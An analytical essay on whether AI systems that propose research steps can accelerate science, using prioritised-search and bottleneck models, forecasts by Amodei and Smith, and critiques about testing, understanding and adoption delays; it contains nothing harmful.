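Most attempts in research fail. The battery team may test dozens of additives in its cells to find one that works, and it spends most of the year on formulations it will throw away. A research tool can shorten each attempt, for instance by charging the cells faster, but the team still has to make every attempt. A system that proposes the next step, if it chooses well, lets the team skip many of them, which is why some people expect such systems to speed up discovery.

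### A thousand candidates

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 candidates, of which 10 work. Each test takes a week, the laboratory runs one test at a time, and it needs a single success. If K of N candidates work and the order is random, the first success comes on average at test number

(N + 1) / (K + 1)

which here is 1,001 / 11, or 91. The 10 working candidates split the 990 failures into 11 runs with an average length of 90, and the laboratory has to get through the first run before it reaches a success. So it spends 90 of its 91 weeks on failures.

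A tool that halves the time per test cuts the search to about 46 weeks. If tests still take a week but a ranking puts all 10 working candidates at random places in the top 100, the first success comes after about 9 weeks (101 / 11). With both improvements, the search takes less than 5 weeks.

The ranking doesn't have to be very good to help. If only 5 of the 10 are in the top 100, the search takes about 17 weeks. If only 2 are, it takes about 34, which still saves more time than halving the length of each test. But if the ranking is misleading and none of the 10 is in the top 100, the laboratory wastes its first 100 weeks and needs about 182 in all, twice as long as with no ranking.

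The possible gain also depends on how rare success is. If 500 of the 1,000 candidates worked, a random search would take two weeks on average, and a perfect ranking could save only one week. The case for better choice is therefore strongest in work such as drug discovery, where nearly every attempt fails, and weaker where most attempts yield something useful.

### Prioritised search

*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) turns this reasoning into an economic model. In it, a predictive model, which may be a scientist's intuition, a theory or an AI system, gives every candidate a probability of success. The innovator tests the candidates from most to least promising and stops at the first success or when no remaining candidate is worth the cost of a test.

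The economists describe the ranked list with a hazard function, a term from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live or machines last. Here it is the search that "survives" for as long as every test fails. The hazard at rank z is

h(z) = probability that test z succeeds, given that all earlier tests failed

In the thousand-candidate example, the hazard of the first test is 1 percent in random order and 10 percent with the ranking. If a success is worth 1 and each test costs c, a test is worth running as long as h(z) is at least c. Let z* be the last rank that meets this condition. The chance that the search succeeds is

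F = 1 − (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(z*))

since the search fails only if every test fails. The expected number of tests, D, is the sum of the chances of reaching each one:

D = 1 + (1 − h(1)) + (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) + …

with z* terms in all. Expected profit is then F − c × D.

Suppose a better predictive model produces a ranking that makes the innovator more likely to have succeeded after any number of tests up to the old stopping point. Agrawal and colleagues' main result is that, if the innovator keeps the same stopping point, the search succeeds more often, takes fewer tests on average and earns more. They sum this up as "better, faster, cheaper" innovation.

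To reach this result, they assume that every success is equally valuable, every test costs the same, no rival is pursuing the same discovery, and there are no false positives. They later relax some of these assumptions. Unequal payoffs can change which candidate should be tested first. Suppose each test costs 1, candidate A has a 10 percent chance of being worth 100, and candidate B has a 50 percent chance of being worth 20. Both have an expected value of 10. The laboratory should test A first, because it can stop if A works but should still try A if B works. The economist Martin Weitzman established this rule in 1979 for a person who pays to open boxes with unknown contents. An AI system that ranks candidates only by their chance of success will therefore put too many safe ones at the top.

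Slow tests also weaken the result because a laboratory that waits months for each answer will test many candidates at once. Suppose the rig in the example holds 40 candidates and each batch takes a week. In random order, the first success comes after 2.8 weeks on average, and with the ranking it nearly always comes in the first week. The ranking still saves about 70 tests, but it speeds up the search less than threefold instead of tenfold, and for a laboratory with plenty of rigs its main benefit is saving money.

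### When better ranking raises the demand for tests

Better choice of the next step can reduce testing, since the laboratory skips the failures, but it can also lead to more testing. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2022), in *Superhuman Science*, found that whether AI-aided prediction raises or lowers the demand for tests depends on the type of innovation.

The table applies the model's formulas to three invented rankings for the battery team. Each test costs 5 percent of the value of a success, so the team tests only candidates with at least a 5 percent chance of succeeding.

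| Ranking | Chance of success, in ranked order | Most tests worth running | Chance the search succeeds | Average number of tests | Profit, as a share of a success's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 10%, 8%, 6%, 4% … | 3 | 22% | 2.7 | 8.5% |
| Sharper | 30%, 10%, 2% … | 2 | 37% | 1.7 | 28.5% |
| Broader | 30%, 20%, 10%, 8%, 6%, 3% … | 5 | 56% | 3.2 | 40.3% |

The sharper ranking reduces testing because it identifies one strong candidate and rules out most of the others. The broader ranking lifts more candidates above the 5 percent line, so an average search takes longer. Over many searches, though, the team would need about 6 tests per success with the broader ranking and 5 with the sharper one, compared with 12 with the current ranking.

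The number of tests worth running also depends on whether one success can replace another. If the team needs only one additive, a strong candidate makes the weaker ones less worth testing. Suppose the team has to choose a batch in advance, and the candidates already in it have a combined 40 percent chance of producing a success. Adding a candidate with a 6 percent chance raises the combined chance by only 0.6 × 6, or 3.6, percentage points, which is too little to justify the cost of a test. But if every additive that works will go into a different product, each 6 percent candidate is worth testing, however good the others are.

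Better ranking of candidates can also justify searches that nobody would otherwise have started. If each test costs 5 percent of what a success is worth, a laboratory wouldn't test a thousand candidates in random order when each has only a 1 percent chance of success. With a ranking whose top 100 candidates have a 10 percent chance each, testing those becomes worthwhile. This may be the largest effect for a whole economy, because it changes which projects get started.

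Agrawal and colleagues conclude in the 2023 paper that hypothesis generation and testing are complements, so improving one makes investment in the other more worthwhile. Better AI systems would encourage laboratories to build more testing capacity, and that capacity would justify better AI systems. They warn that the gains may not appear without heavy investment in testing, and they don't claim that this cycle will start by itself.

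### The objection that ideas are already plentiful

Scientists often reply that they already have plenty of ideas. For example, a chemist with a list of a hundred untested additives has little use for an AI system that suggests a thousand more.

The objection holds for systems that only add candidates to the list. If someone adds 9,000 useless candidates to the original 1,000, a search in random order takes 10,001 / 11, or about 909 weeks, which is ten times as long as before. A ranking that still puts the 10 working candidates in the top 100 keeps the search at 9 weeks. The gain comes from the order, so a system that never proposes an idea of its own could still provide it by ranking the ideas already in the chemist's notebook.

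A stronger version of the objection is that scientists already rank their ideas by theory, experience and gossip from other laboratories. Suppose the chemist's own judgement puts 5 of the 10 working candidates in the top 100, so that the search takes 17 weeks. A system that moves all 10 into the top 100 cuts this to about 9 weeks, a much smaller gain than the tenfold gain over random order. Halving the test time instead would cut the search to just over 8 weeks.

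A system that proposes the next research step can therefore add a lot only if people's current choices leave a lot of room for improvement. Two general reasons to think they do are the large number of possible steps and the limits on what one person can know.

### Combinations of ideas

In 1998, Weitzman built a model of economic growth in which new ideas are combinations of old ones. A stock of A ideas yields 2^A − 1 combinations, so each new idea roughly doubles the total. Thirty ideas yield about a billion combinations, and forty yield about a trillion.

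People's capacity to search combinations of ideas grows much more slowly than the number of combinations. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal and colleagues assume that the number of combinations a team can effectively search is about 0.69 times the number of existing ideas. Going from thirty ideas to forty raises that number by a third, from 21 to 28, while the number of possible combinations grows a thousandfold. The economists chose this formula because it keeps their equations simple, so the figure of 21 is not an estimate of what any real team can do. But the share of combinations a team can search would still fall sharply under a much more generous assumption. A team that could examine a million combinations would cover a thousandth of the possibilities with thirty ideas and a millionth with forty.

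The economist Paul Romer illustrated the point with a child's chemistry set, in which N jars also allow 2^N − 1 mixtures. Agrawal and colleagues think it is more useful to see these as combinations of designs than of ideas, because AI has so far helped most with designs. They credit Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, with three conditions that make a problem suitable for AI: a space of combinations too large to search exhaustively, a clear measure of success, and enough real or simulated data to train a model. The battery team's choice of additive might meet all three, but its decision to spend a year on winter capacity probably meets only the first.

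Physicists make a similar case for theories. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) argue that scientists guided by intuition have found promising parts of the space of possible models but left most of it unexplored. Some of them built Denario, a system of cooperating agents. In one demonstration, when asked, it identified on its own the hidden symmetries that keep certain modified theories of gravity free of a known mathematical defect. The physicists add that even where physical experiments limit the pace of research, AI can compare a hypothesis with far more past results than one person could, and so improve the design of the next experiment.

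People have tried almost none of the possible combinations, but most of the untried ones are worthless, so the size of the space is weaker evidence for this view than it looks. Better search can matter much only if scientists have missed good combinations that a machine can recognise.

### The burden of knowledge

Some of those missed combinations probably lie between specialisms. The economist Benjamin Jones has argued that as a field accumulates results, newcomers have to learn more before they can add to it, which he calls the burden of knowledge. They respond by training for longer, specialising more narrowly and working in larger teams, so each of them knows a shrinking share of the field.

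This disproportionately hinders the search for combinations of ideas. Imagine a field with 1,000 ideas and ten specialists, each of whom knows a different hundred. Each specialist knows a tenth of the ideas but can see only about 1 percent of the possible pairs, since seeing a pair requires knowing both ideas. Together the ten specialists know every idea, but for about 90 percent of the pairs, no single specialist knows both. They can find those pairs only by talking to each other, and they have to guess whom to talk to.

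A model that can draw on the literature of all ten specialisms has no such barrier. Robin's proposal of ripasudil for dry macular degeneration connected published findings in this way. Jimenez and colleagues also think AI is well suited to combining areas of expertise that no one person can command, although they expect people to keep framing the important questions.

But the literature leaves out much of what a specialist knows, such as which laboratory's measurements to distrust. So the burden of knowledge is a better argument for machines that suggest connections than for machines that judge them, but judging produces most of the gain in the thousand-candidate example.

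### Amodei's and Smith's forecasts

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. That period begins once "powerful AI" exists, which he defines as a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. The system would design experiments and either run them through robots or tell people which ones to do, as a professor tells graduate students.

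The forecast rests on an argument about how biology advances. Amodei estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, such as genome sequencing or CRISPR gene editing. Amodei thinks these discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers, and gives several reasons. The same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests "skill and not random search". Many of the discoveries could have been made years earlier. Successful projects often began small, with little support. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

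If Amodei is right about skill, the ability to choose the next step well is rare and valuable, as this view requires. Repeated success is decent evidence of such skill, because the same person would seldom succeed twice by luck alone. But it could also come from money, equipment and the good students a famous laboratory attracts, and a better proposal would supply none of these.

The argument about delay has a similar weakness. Amodei writes that scientists had known since the 1980s that CRISPR was part of bacteria's immune system, but that it took another 25 years for anyone to see its use in gene editing. But in the 1980s researchers had seen only unusual repeated sequences in bacterial DNA. Others had to show in the 2000s that the repeats belonged to an immune system, and then work out how it cuts DNA. A better choice of question might have led to those experiments sooner, but they would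 still have been necessary.

Amodei doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because experiments take time and some have to wait for the results of others. His forecast is for an AI that does nearly all of a biologist's work, so only part of the predicted speed-up would come from better proposals. Other heads of AI companies have made similar predictions. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) collects several of these predictions and describes the group's own position as "cautiously ambivalent". Agrawal and colleagues point out that optimistic timelines help these executives raise money.

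The economics blogger Noah Smith (2026), who has no AI company to finance, is nearly as hopeful. In *A golden age of science is coming*, written in late October, he expected the next few decades to be an "absolutely amazing time for human science". His main argument is that AI removes the limit on the number of researchers. Universities can train more scientists, but the most able people tend to enter research first, so expansion lowers average ability. Smith cites the economists Ekerdt and Wu, who estimated that this effect had reduced the average ability of American researchers by 37 to 53 percent. Adding AI agents requires only more chips and data centres, and many agents could pursue different questions at the same time.

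Smith also argues that AI removes the burden of knowledge, because an agent can take in a whole literature quickly, move to a new field more easily than a person can, and show human scientists where the frontier is.

These arguments support the case for better choice to different degrees. More artificial researchers would produce more ideas, which would do little for a laboratory that already has a thousand candidates and one charging rig. Mastering the literature faster could improve how the laboratory ranks those candidates. Smith concedes that it is far too early to know how much AI will raise productivity, and calls the achievements so far minor and preliminary.

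If Smith is right about the burden of knowledge, AI would improve the choice of the next step in many fields at once. Agrawal and colleagues therefore class AI as an "invention of a method of invention", a phrase economists first used for hybrid corn.

### Deciding what to build

In software, the argument for choosing the next step better has come from people who build products. Andrew Ng, who teaches AI at Stanford and works with start-up teams, argues in *How to Get Through the Product Management Bottleneck* (2025) that with AI coding assistants, the new constraint is deciding what to build, especially in early projects. He compares this to the typewriter, which made writing easier and left authors stuck on what to write.

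Suppose a team takes two weeks to decide on a feature and four weeks to write the code, so deciding takes a third of the cycle. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the cycle falls from 6 weeks to 2.4, and deciding takes five-sixths of it. Halving the time to decide would then save a full week, while eliminating the remaining coding time would save only 0.4 weeks.

The tenfold figure matches Ng's Stanford lecture slides, but only for prototypes. For software that companies depend on, Ng suggests a gain of perhaps 50 percent. With that smaller gain, coding in the example would still take 2.7 weeks and remain the longer step. Ng also reports in the slides that teams now employ fewer engineers for each product manager, sometimes only one. In April, he repeated in the newsletter The Batch (2026) that teams must spend a greater share of their time deciding what to build.

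Ng's remedy is better human judgement. When one of Ng's teams couldn't agree which of four features users would prefer, it surveyed about 1,000 users, and the answers contradicted Ng's expectation. Ng advises managers to use such results to correct their general picture of what users want and then decide quickly, rather than simply build the winner, because the corrected picture will also improve later decisions. Ng makes an exception for tasks such as choosing which advertisements to show, which involve far too many decisions for a person to review and where an automated system can learn from clicks.

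Ng's account shows that good choices have become more valuable, but not that AI can make them. A proposing system would ease the constraint only if it predicted users' reactions faster or more accurately than a product manager does. Because coding now takes less work, a team can also build several versions and see how users react instead of predicting it, and Ng's slides recommend building 20 prototypes. In terms of prioritised search, each test takes less work, so the order matters less. But people still have to use all 20 prototypes, and a team with a hundred willing users will want to choose which versions to show them first.

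## The view that testing, understanding and adoption set the pace

Many economists and scientists think that testing a proposed step, understanding the result and putting it to use set the pace of research. On this view, better proposals help only as much as those later steps allow. Similarly, a team with a hundred willing users can test only so many prototypes in a week, however well it chooses among them.

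### A model of research bottlenecks

The economist who described the burden of knowledge has also built a model of what holds AI back. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a set of tasks that either people or machines perform. Machines here include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. A laboratory with a fixed budget divides the money among the tasks so as to make the fastest progress it can, and that progress depends on a kind of average:

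rate of progress = k × (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

where r is the output at each task and k covers other influences, such as how hard the field has become. The Greek letter theta (θ) sets how much the weakest tasks count. When it is 1, the formula gives an ordinary average. When it is −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which low values dominate. Suppose research has only two tasks and each has an output of 1, so that either average is 1. If one output rises to a million, the ordinary average rises to about 500,000, but the harmonic mean stays just below 2.

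The model has two other main quantities, the share of tasks that machines perform and how productive they are at them. If θ is −1 and the laboratory divides its budget in the best way, the formula becomes

rate of progress = k × budget / [g × √(machine cost) + (1 − g) × √(human cost)]²

where g is the machines' share of tasks and each cost is the money it takes to produce one unit of output. More productive machines have a lower cost. Conveniently, each term's share of the bracket equals its share of research spending, which is something accountants can measure.

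Labour takes about two-thirds of research spending in American and OECD statistics, leaving a third for everything else. The calculation here treats that third as the machines' share. If machines became infinitely productive at their present tasks, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. This combines two increases of 50 percent (1.5 × 1.5). The laboratory could move the freed third of its budget to human tasks, raising their output by 50 percent. Average output across all tasks would rise by another 50 percent because the machine tasks would no longer limit it.

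Much of that third pays for buildings, materials and instruments that AI cannot replace. If AI performs only half of the machine tasks, infinite productivity on those tasks multiplies the rate by 1.44. The gains become large only when AI also takes over tasks that people do now. The table gives the upper limits. Jones calculates every case except the 50 percent one, which follows from the same formula.

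| Tasks at which machines become infinitely productive | Limit on the rate of progress |
|---|---|
| Half of present machine tasks | 1.44 times |
| All present machine tasks | 2.25 times |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 4 times |
| All machine tasks and 50% of human tasks | 9 times |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 225 times |

In this model, the share of research tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. For a tenfold acceleration, AI has to take over slightly more than half of human research tasks, however capable it is. If it takes over 80 percent of them, machines need to be only about ten times as productive as they are now. Jones applies this to Amodei's forecast of millions of artificial geniuses. If more than half of what researchers do requires hands and equipment, these AI systems will not produce a tenfold acceleration.

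The limits also differ by field, because thinking makes up nearly all the work in pure mathematics and much less of it in drug development or particle physics. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that deep thought and routine mathematical labour make up 90 percent of the bottleneck in pure mathematics, and that AI could therefore speed the field up about tenfold. He adds that these proportions could change as AI improves. Jones's formula gives a higher limit, a hundredfold, for a field where 90 percent of spending becomes free, because it assumes the laboratory can spend the money it saves on the remaining tenth. That assumption is reasonable if the remaining work is checking proofs, since a department can hire more checkers, but too generous if the remaining work is waiting for a cell culture to grow, which extra money does not speed up.

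### How strong the bottlenecks are

All these figures depend on θ. If θ is −0.5, the limit rises from 2.25 to 3.4, and as θ approaches zero, the limit disappears.

Jones has three reasons for putting θ near −1. He and Mohammad Ahmadpoor had earlier estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, and found it was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the median field. In computing, Amdahl's law combines the speeds of a system's parts in a harmonic mean, which corresponds to a θ of exactly −1. Jones also points to particular research tasks at which machines have become enormously better. Inverting the matrix for one large regression would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, yet economists' understanding of the economy hasn't improved at anything like that rate.

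The regression example is good evidence against a θ near 1, because under an ordinary average computers would have transformed economics. It is much weaker evidence on whether θ is −1 or −0.5. The estimate from hundreds of fields is more precise, but it is based on differences between the people on research teams rather than between their machines. The most important figure here is how well a brilliant proposal makes up for a slow laboratory, and nobody has measured it.

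### Cheaper choices and better ones

Jones does not apply the model to proposing alone, but it can be used to estimate the effect. If choosing what to try takes 10 percent of research spending, and AI makes the choosing free without improving the choices, the bracket shrinks to 0.9 of its size. The rate of progress then rises by a factor of 1 / 0.9², or about 1.23. The 10 percent is only an assumption, and at 20 percent the factor would be about 1.56.

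This assumes that automating the choice of the next step only saves the work of choosing. But a better choice also makes the next test more likely to succeed. In the formula, that has the same effect as more productive testing, because each success then takes fewer tests on average.

Suppose the battery team spends 10 percent of its budget on choosing formulations, 60 percent on making and testing cells, and 30 percent on everything else, and that its hit rate, the share of formulations that work, is 5 percent. If a system doubles the hit rate, the testing cost per success halves. The table shows the results of the same formula for several hit rates, with the cost of choosing set to zero.

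| Quality of the free choices | Hit rate | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than the team's own | 2.5% | 0.76 times |
| The same | 5% | 1.23 times |
| Better | 10% | 1.9 times |
| Much better | 50% | 4.2 times |
| Perfect | 100% | 5.3 times |

The quality of the choices affects the team's pace far more than how quickly they are made. A system that made proposals instantly, but ones half as good, would slow the team down by about a quarter. Even a perfect system could make the team at most 5.3 times as fast, because the team would still have to test each winning proposal and do the remaining 30 percent of the work.

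Agrawal and colleagues' formula has no such limit. It multiplies the productivities of the four stages, so a tenfold rise in the hit rate raises the total tenfold.

However, they measure discoveries per scientist and assume a team large enough to run all the tests it needs in each period. Under that assumption, better-aimed tests reduce the number of scientists a team needs but don't necessarily make the discovery come sooner. Progress speeds up only if the scientists who are no longer needed move to other problems.

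Within a search, multiplying the number of tests a month by the share that succeed gives the number of successes a month. But when steps follow one another and each takes a fixed time, their durations have to be added instead. In the thousand-candidate example, ranking cut the search from 91 weeks to 9. If the laboratory must then put its candidate through 100 weeks of trials, the whole project takes 191 weeks without ranking and 109 with it. Ranking makes the search ten times as fast but the project only 1.75 times as fast, and even an instant search would leave 100 weeks of trials.

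Candidates can also fail in later trials. Suppose four out of five do, and the laboratory starts a new search after each failure. It will need about five rounds, which take 955 weeks in total without the ranking and 545 with it. If the system could also predict the later trials well enough to double the success rate to two in five, the total would fall to about 270 weeks. Long trials therefore weaken the case for a system that predicts only the first laboratory test, but strengthen the case for one that also predicts which candidates will pass the later trials. Such a system is harder to build because few candidates reach those trials, which leaves fewer results to learn from.

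### Automating research a little at a time

The bottleneck argument can also support the case for AI systems that propose research steps. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Choosing is therefore a bottleneck that faster computers have not removed, and a system that proposed good research steps would remove it. Jones adds that economic growth will accelerate only when machines have taken over the vast majority of such "weak links".

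He, Benjamin Jones and Philippe Aghion had studied this gradual process in a 2019 model. In *What if we could automate invention?*, the economist Matt Clancy explains it with an example. Technology advances in steps, and each step takes twice as many years of inventors' work as the last. The number of inventors grows by 0.7 percent a year, so it doubles every century, and technology advances one step in that time.

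Now suppose machines take over 2.3 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and the people who did those tasks move to the ones that are left. The number of people working on each remaining task grows by about 3 percent a year, with 0.7 points from population growth and 2.3 from automation. That number doubles in 23 years, so a step now takes 23 years. After a century machines perform 90 percent of the tasks, but the next step still takes 23 years because it isn't complete until people have finished their part.

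Automation makes progress more than four times as fast in this example, but progress never accelerates beyond that. The pace depends on how quickly machines take over further tasks, not on how many they already perform. If AI took over the choice of research steps within a few years, the people who used to choose them would move to other work, and progress would speed up during that shift. Clancy notes that an unusually large leap in automation brings an unusually large leap in growth, but these leaps average out over time. The discoveries made during the leap would remain, but the faster pace would last only if machines kept taking over more tasks.

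The result depends on every task being essential. As an alternative, Clancy describes a field where machines can analyse data but only people can run experiments. If scientists can make just as many discoveries with far fewer experiments and much more analysis, automating the analysis is nearly as good as automating both, and progress can accelerate. Clancy thinks bottlenecks probably do exist for a large share of research tasks. Well-aimed proposals fall between the two cases, because they replace most of the experiments in a search with computation, but somebody still has to run at least one test on the candidate that works.

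Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use American economic history to estimate how strong these effects are. To measure which tasks machines had taken over in each period, they had ChatGPT list tasks and judge how far each was automated in a given year. They call this measurement "heroic". On their central assumptions, if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, productivity growth in American private business from then to 2023 would have been at least 87 percent lower. Machines improve much faster than people do, so most of the productivity gain came from using them for more tasks. This agrees with Benjamin Jones's emphasis on breadth.

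The economists then project two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent above their previous trend. An earlier version of the model gave a 19 percent gain after forty years, and the economists warn that the numbers may change again. If machines throughout the economy instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches 6.1 percent in 2030 and 9.6 percent in 2040. Incomes in the model then become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need human labour. The economists regard the two projections as extremes and expect a mixture.

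Much of the caution in the first projection comes from its assumption about how easily one task can replace another. The model's setting corresponds to a θ of about −2.3, so its bottlenecks are tighter than Benjamin Jones's. The effect is clearest in a simpler calculation in the same paper, where AI becomes infinitely productive at all the work people do by thinking. The economists take this work to be a third of GDP. Output rises by 18 percent at their setting and by 50 percent at a θ of −1, and it more than triples at a θ of about −0.3.

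Critics tend to dispute the constraints or the timing. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey attributes the gap between the two camps largely to whether they see weak links as a serious limit on growth. Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) responds to a talk Charles Jones gave on the model. It reports 13 percent growth by 2040 in the fastest scenario, up from the March version. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then, believing automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. They mainly disagree about how soon AI will take over the remaining tasks, which can't be determined from the history of tractors and spreadsheets.

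The gains from faster research also depend on the rest of the economy. Benjamin Jones describes a double bottleneck in which slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back overall progress. For example, cures for cancer would add less to the average lifespan than one might hope if heart disease and dementia remained. But he also stresses that a modest acceleration would matter enormously. Over 150 years, living standards rise about 15-fold at 1.8 percent annual growth and about 50-fold at 2.6 percent.

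### More papers without more progress

Economic models mostly leave out why the human tasks take as long as they do. In *Could AI slow science?*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor look at the institutions in which people do those tasks and suspect that AI could slow progress. They start from what they call the production-progress paradox. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the available measures, stayed constant or slowed.

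For one of those measures, Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s. The scientists rated the later discoveries about as important as the earlier ones, despite the huge growth in science over that period. A second measure is the age of the prize-winning work. Clancy found that about 90 percent of the papers behind the 1970 prizes had appeared in the preceding 20 years, but by 2015 the figure was 50 percent. A third study found that "disruptive" papers, which later researchers cite without also citing the work that came before, make up a shrinking share of all papers.

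None of these measures is very good. Prize committees may take longer to recognise important work. The disruption measure depends on citation habits, and it classes the AlphaFold paper as not disruptive. In a reply to readers in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor call the disruption finding preliminary and say this is why they offer five lines of evidence. They also concede that, although progress has clearly declined relative to the people and money that go into science, the trend in total progress is less clear. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that more papers do not bring proportionately more progress, but much weaker that the papers themselves are slowing science down.

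They do have a mechanism for the second claim. A scientist can read only so many papers a year, and a study of large fields found that a flood of papers pushes attention towards work that is already well cited, so new ideas are less likely to be noticed. Universities and funders meanwhile reward scientists for the number of papers they publish, because papers are easy to count. On this view, using AI to produce more papers would not remove the bottleneck, which is scientists' limited capacity to read and take up new ideas.

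The comparison is a better fit for a system that writes papers than for one that chooses experiments. A laboratory could use the proposals of the second kind to run more projects and publish all of them, which would lengthen the queue, or to drop weak projects before anyone starts, which would shorten it. Which of these happens depends on what the laboratory's funders reward.

Errors create more work for other researchers, who spend time building on faulty results or tracking down what went wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor report that mistakes in the use of machine learning affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields, even before generative AI.

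Understanding can be a bottleneck too, because a model can predict very well without explaining anything. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe kept their predictions accurate by adding epicycles, small extra circles in the planets' paths. Astronomers later adopted the model with the Sun at the centre because it was much simpler, though it was not noticeably more accurate. A system that ranked proposals by accuracy alone could have kept recommending more epicycles.

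Developers could include simplicity in the score, so this is not a permanent barrier. It also matters less when a result is useful without an explanation. A battery maker can sell a cell with a better additive before anyone knows why the additive works, but a physicist who wants a theory of what happens at the electrode needs the explanation itself.

### Adoption and the computer paradox

A proposal that has survived testing still has to reach the people who could use it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that adoption lags far behind invention in fields where mistakes are dangerous. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) extend the argument to AI's effect on society in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they expect the pace of that transformation to depend more on changes in people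 and organisations than on the technology.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as one example. Some technologists predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and sceptics reply that the real delay is in clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and risks to patients. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics about the delay, but think the next step is to ask what prevents drug developers from doing more of the testing by computer, and whether regulators could work differently.

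Biomedical researchers face many such delays well before a drug reaches a trial, as Blekhman describes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. A successful grant application takes 12 to 18 months to bring in any money. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and some experiments then have to wait for the mice to grow old. Ethics reviews, contracts between universities and the training of new scientists add months or years more. Blekhman calculates that if reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5 percent of a project's time, doing them a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5 percent.

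Like the calculation that gave 1.23 times, this one overlooks the possibility that the hypotheses would be better than before. If two out of three mouse colonies were bred to test false ideas, a system that identified one of those ideas in advance would save a third of the breeding, which is far more than 5 percent of the project. Blekhman's argument is stronger for delays such as hiring and contracts, which take as long for a good idea as for a bad one, although a laboratory with fewer failed projects would face them less often.

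Blekhman compares the situation with the early decades of business computing. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In a recent study of executives, about 90 percent of firms said that AI had made no measurable difference to their productivity over three years. But that study covered businesses in general, few of which use AI to choose experiments.

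The computer paradox ended when productivity rose in the late 1990s, more than a decade after Solow's remark. Blekhman attributes the rise to firms that had retrained their staff and reorganised their work around what computers did well. The comparison therefore supports expecting a delay in AI's benefits rather than a permanent limit on them. Blekhman wants universities and funders to start reorganising now, for instance by deciding on grants within four weeks.

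A San Francisco start-up called Capable has already tried something similar. It announced a laboratory that can go from an AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its platform designs drugs, and the others include rapid synthesis, quality control, and testing in cells and mice. Capable also got its animal experiments approved in advance and keeps veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed came from the reorganised laboratory and not from the AI. However, the 24 hours measure only how quickly data arrive, and a fast laboratory testing poor designs would produce failures sooner. The start-up is therefore better evidence that the delays can be removed than that the AI's choices don't matter.

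### Automated laboratories and simulated tests

The most direct response to the bottleneck argument is to add capacity at the bottleneck. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study by Cavalli, which found that specialist laboratories hired more biologists after AlphaFold appeared, to check and interpret its predictions. Robots could add capacity faster than hiring. Google DeepMind describes AI agents as "conjecture machines" that make ideas abundant while testing stays slow and costly, and says this is why it and companies such as Ginkgo Bioworks and Lila Sciences are investing in automated laboratories. The US National Science Foundation has also put $100 million towards a national network of automated laboratories.

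Google DeepMind acknowledges that automated laboratories suit only some fields, are expensive to build and are still at an early stage. They also can't speed up the experiment itself, since cells need time to grow and chemical reactions take time to finish.

The gains from laboratory robots also overlap with those from better proposals. In the project with 91 weeks of searching and 100 weeks of later trials, robots that run each laboratory test in a tenth of the time would cut the total from 191 weeks to 109, as the ranking did. Using both would bring it to 101 weeks, so adding the second saves only 8. Halving the length of the trials would then save 50. A laboratory with slow later trials therefore has little reason to expect the gains from AI and robots to multiply, though having both would let it search for many more candidates at once.

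Simulation could shorten the trials as well as the search, but the difficulty is getting people to trust the results. Agrawal and colleagues describe a project in which scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech ran 40 million quantum-chemistry simulations and used them to train a model. The model screened metal-organic frameworks, crystals full of tiny cavities, for their ability to take carbon dioxide out of the air. Critics said the selected materials had problems binding carbon dioxide, and one wished the team had "computed a bit less and thought a bit more". A team member replied that the team had aimed to try out more sophisticated techniques, not to identify new materials conclusively.

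A simulation can replace an experiment only where earlier experiments have shown that it predicts the result. It should therefore work best for variations on things people have already tested, and less well for unfamiliar mechanisms, where a laboratory would most like to avoid a long trial. A fairly good simulation can still be useful for ranking candidates, because the laboratory will test the top ones anyway, but a regulator deciding whether to approve a drug needs much stronger evidence.

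Mathematics has largely avoided this problem because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. As testing has become easier, understanding has become the constraint. Thang Luong, who led the work on Google DeepMind's proof-writing agent Aletheia, expects "serious 'proof indigestion'" as AI systems produce breakthroughs faster than people can review them. His colleague Alex Davies can imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians work to understand them and decide which questions deserve attention. However, a checked theorem is a validated result even if nobody understands it yet, and another AI system can use it in the next proof before anyone reads it.

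## The view that progress would accelerate once machines run the whole research cycle

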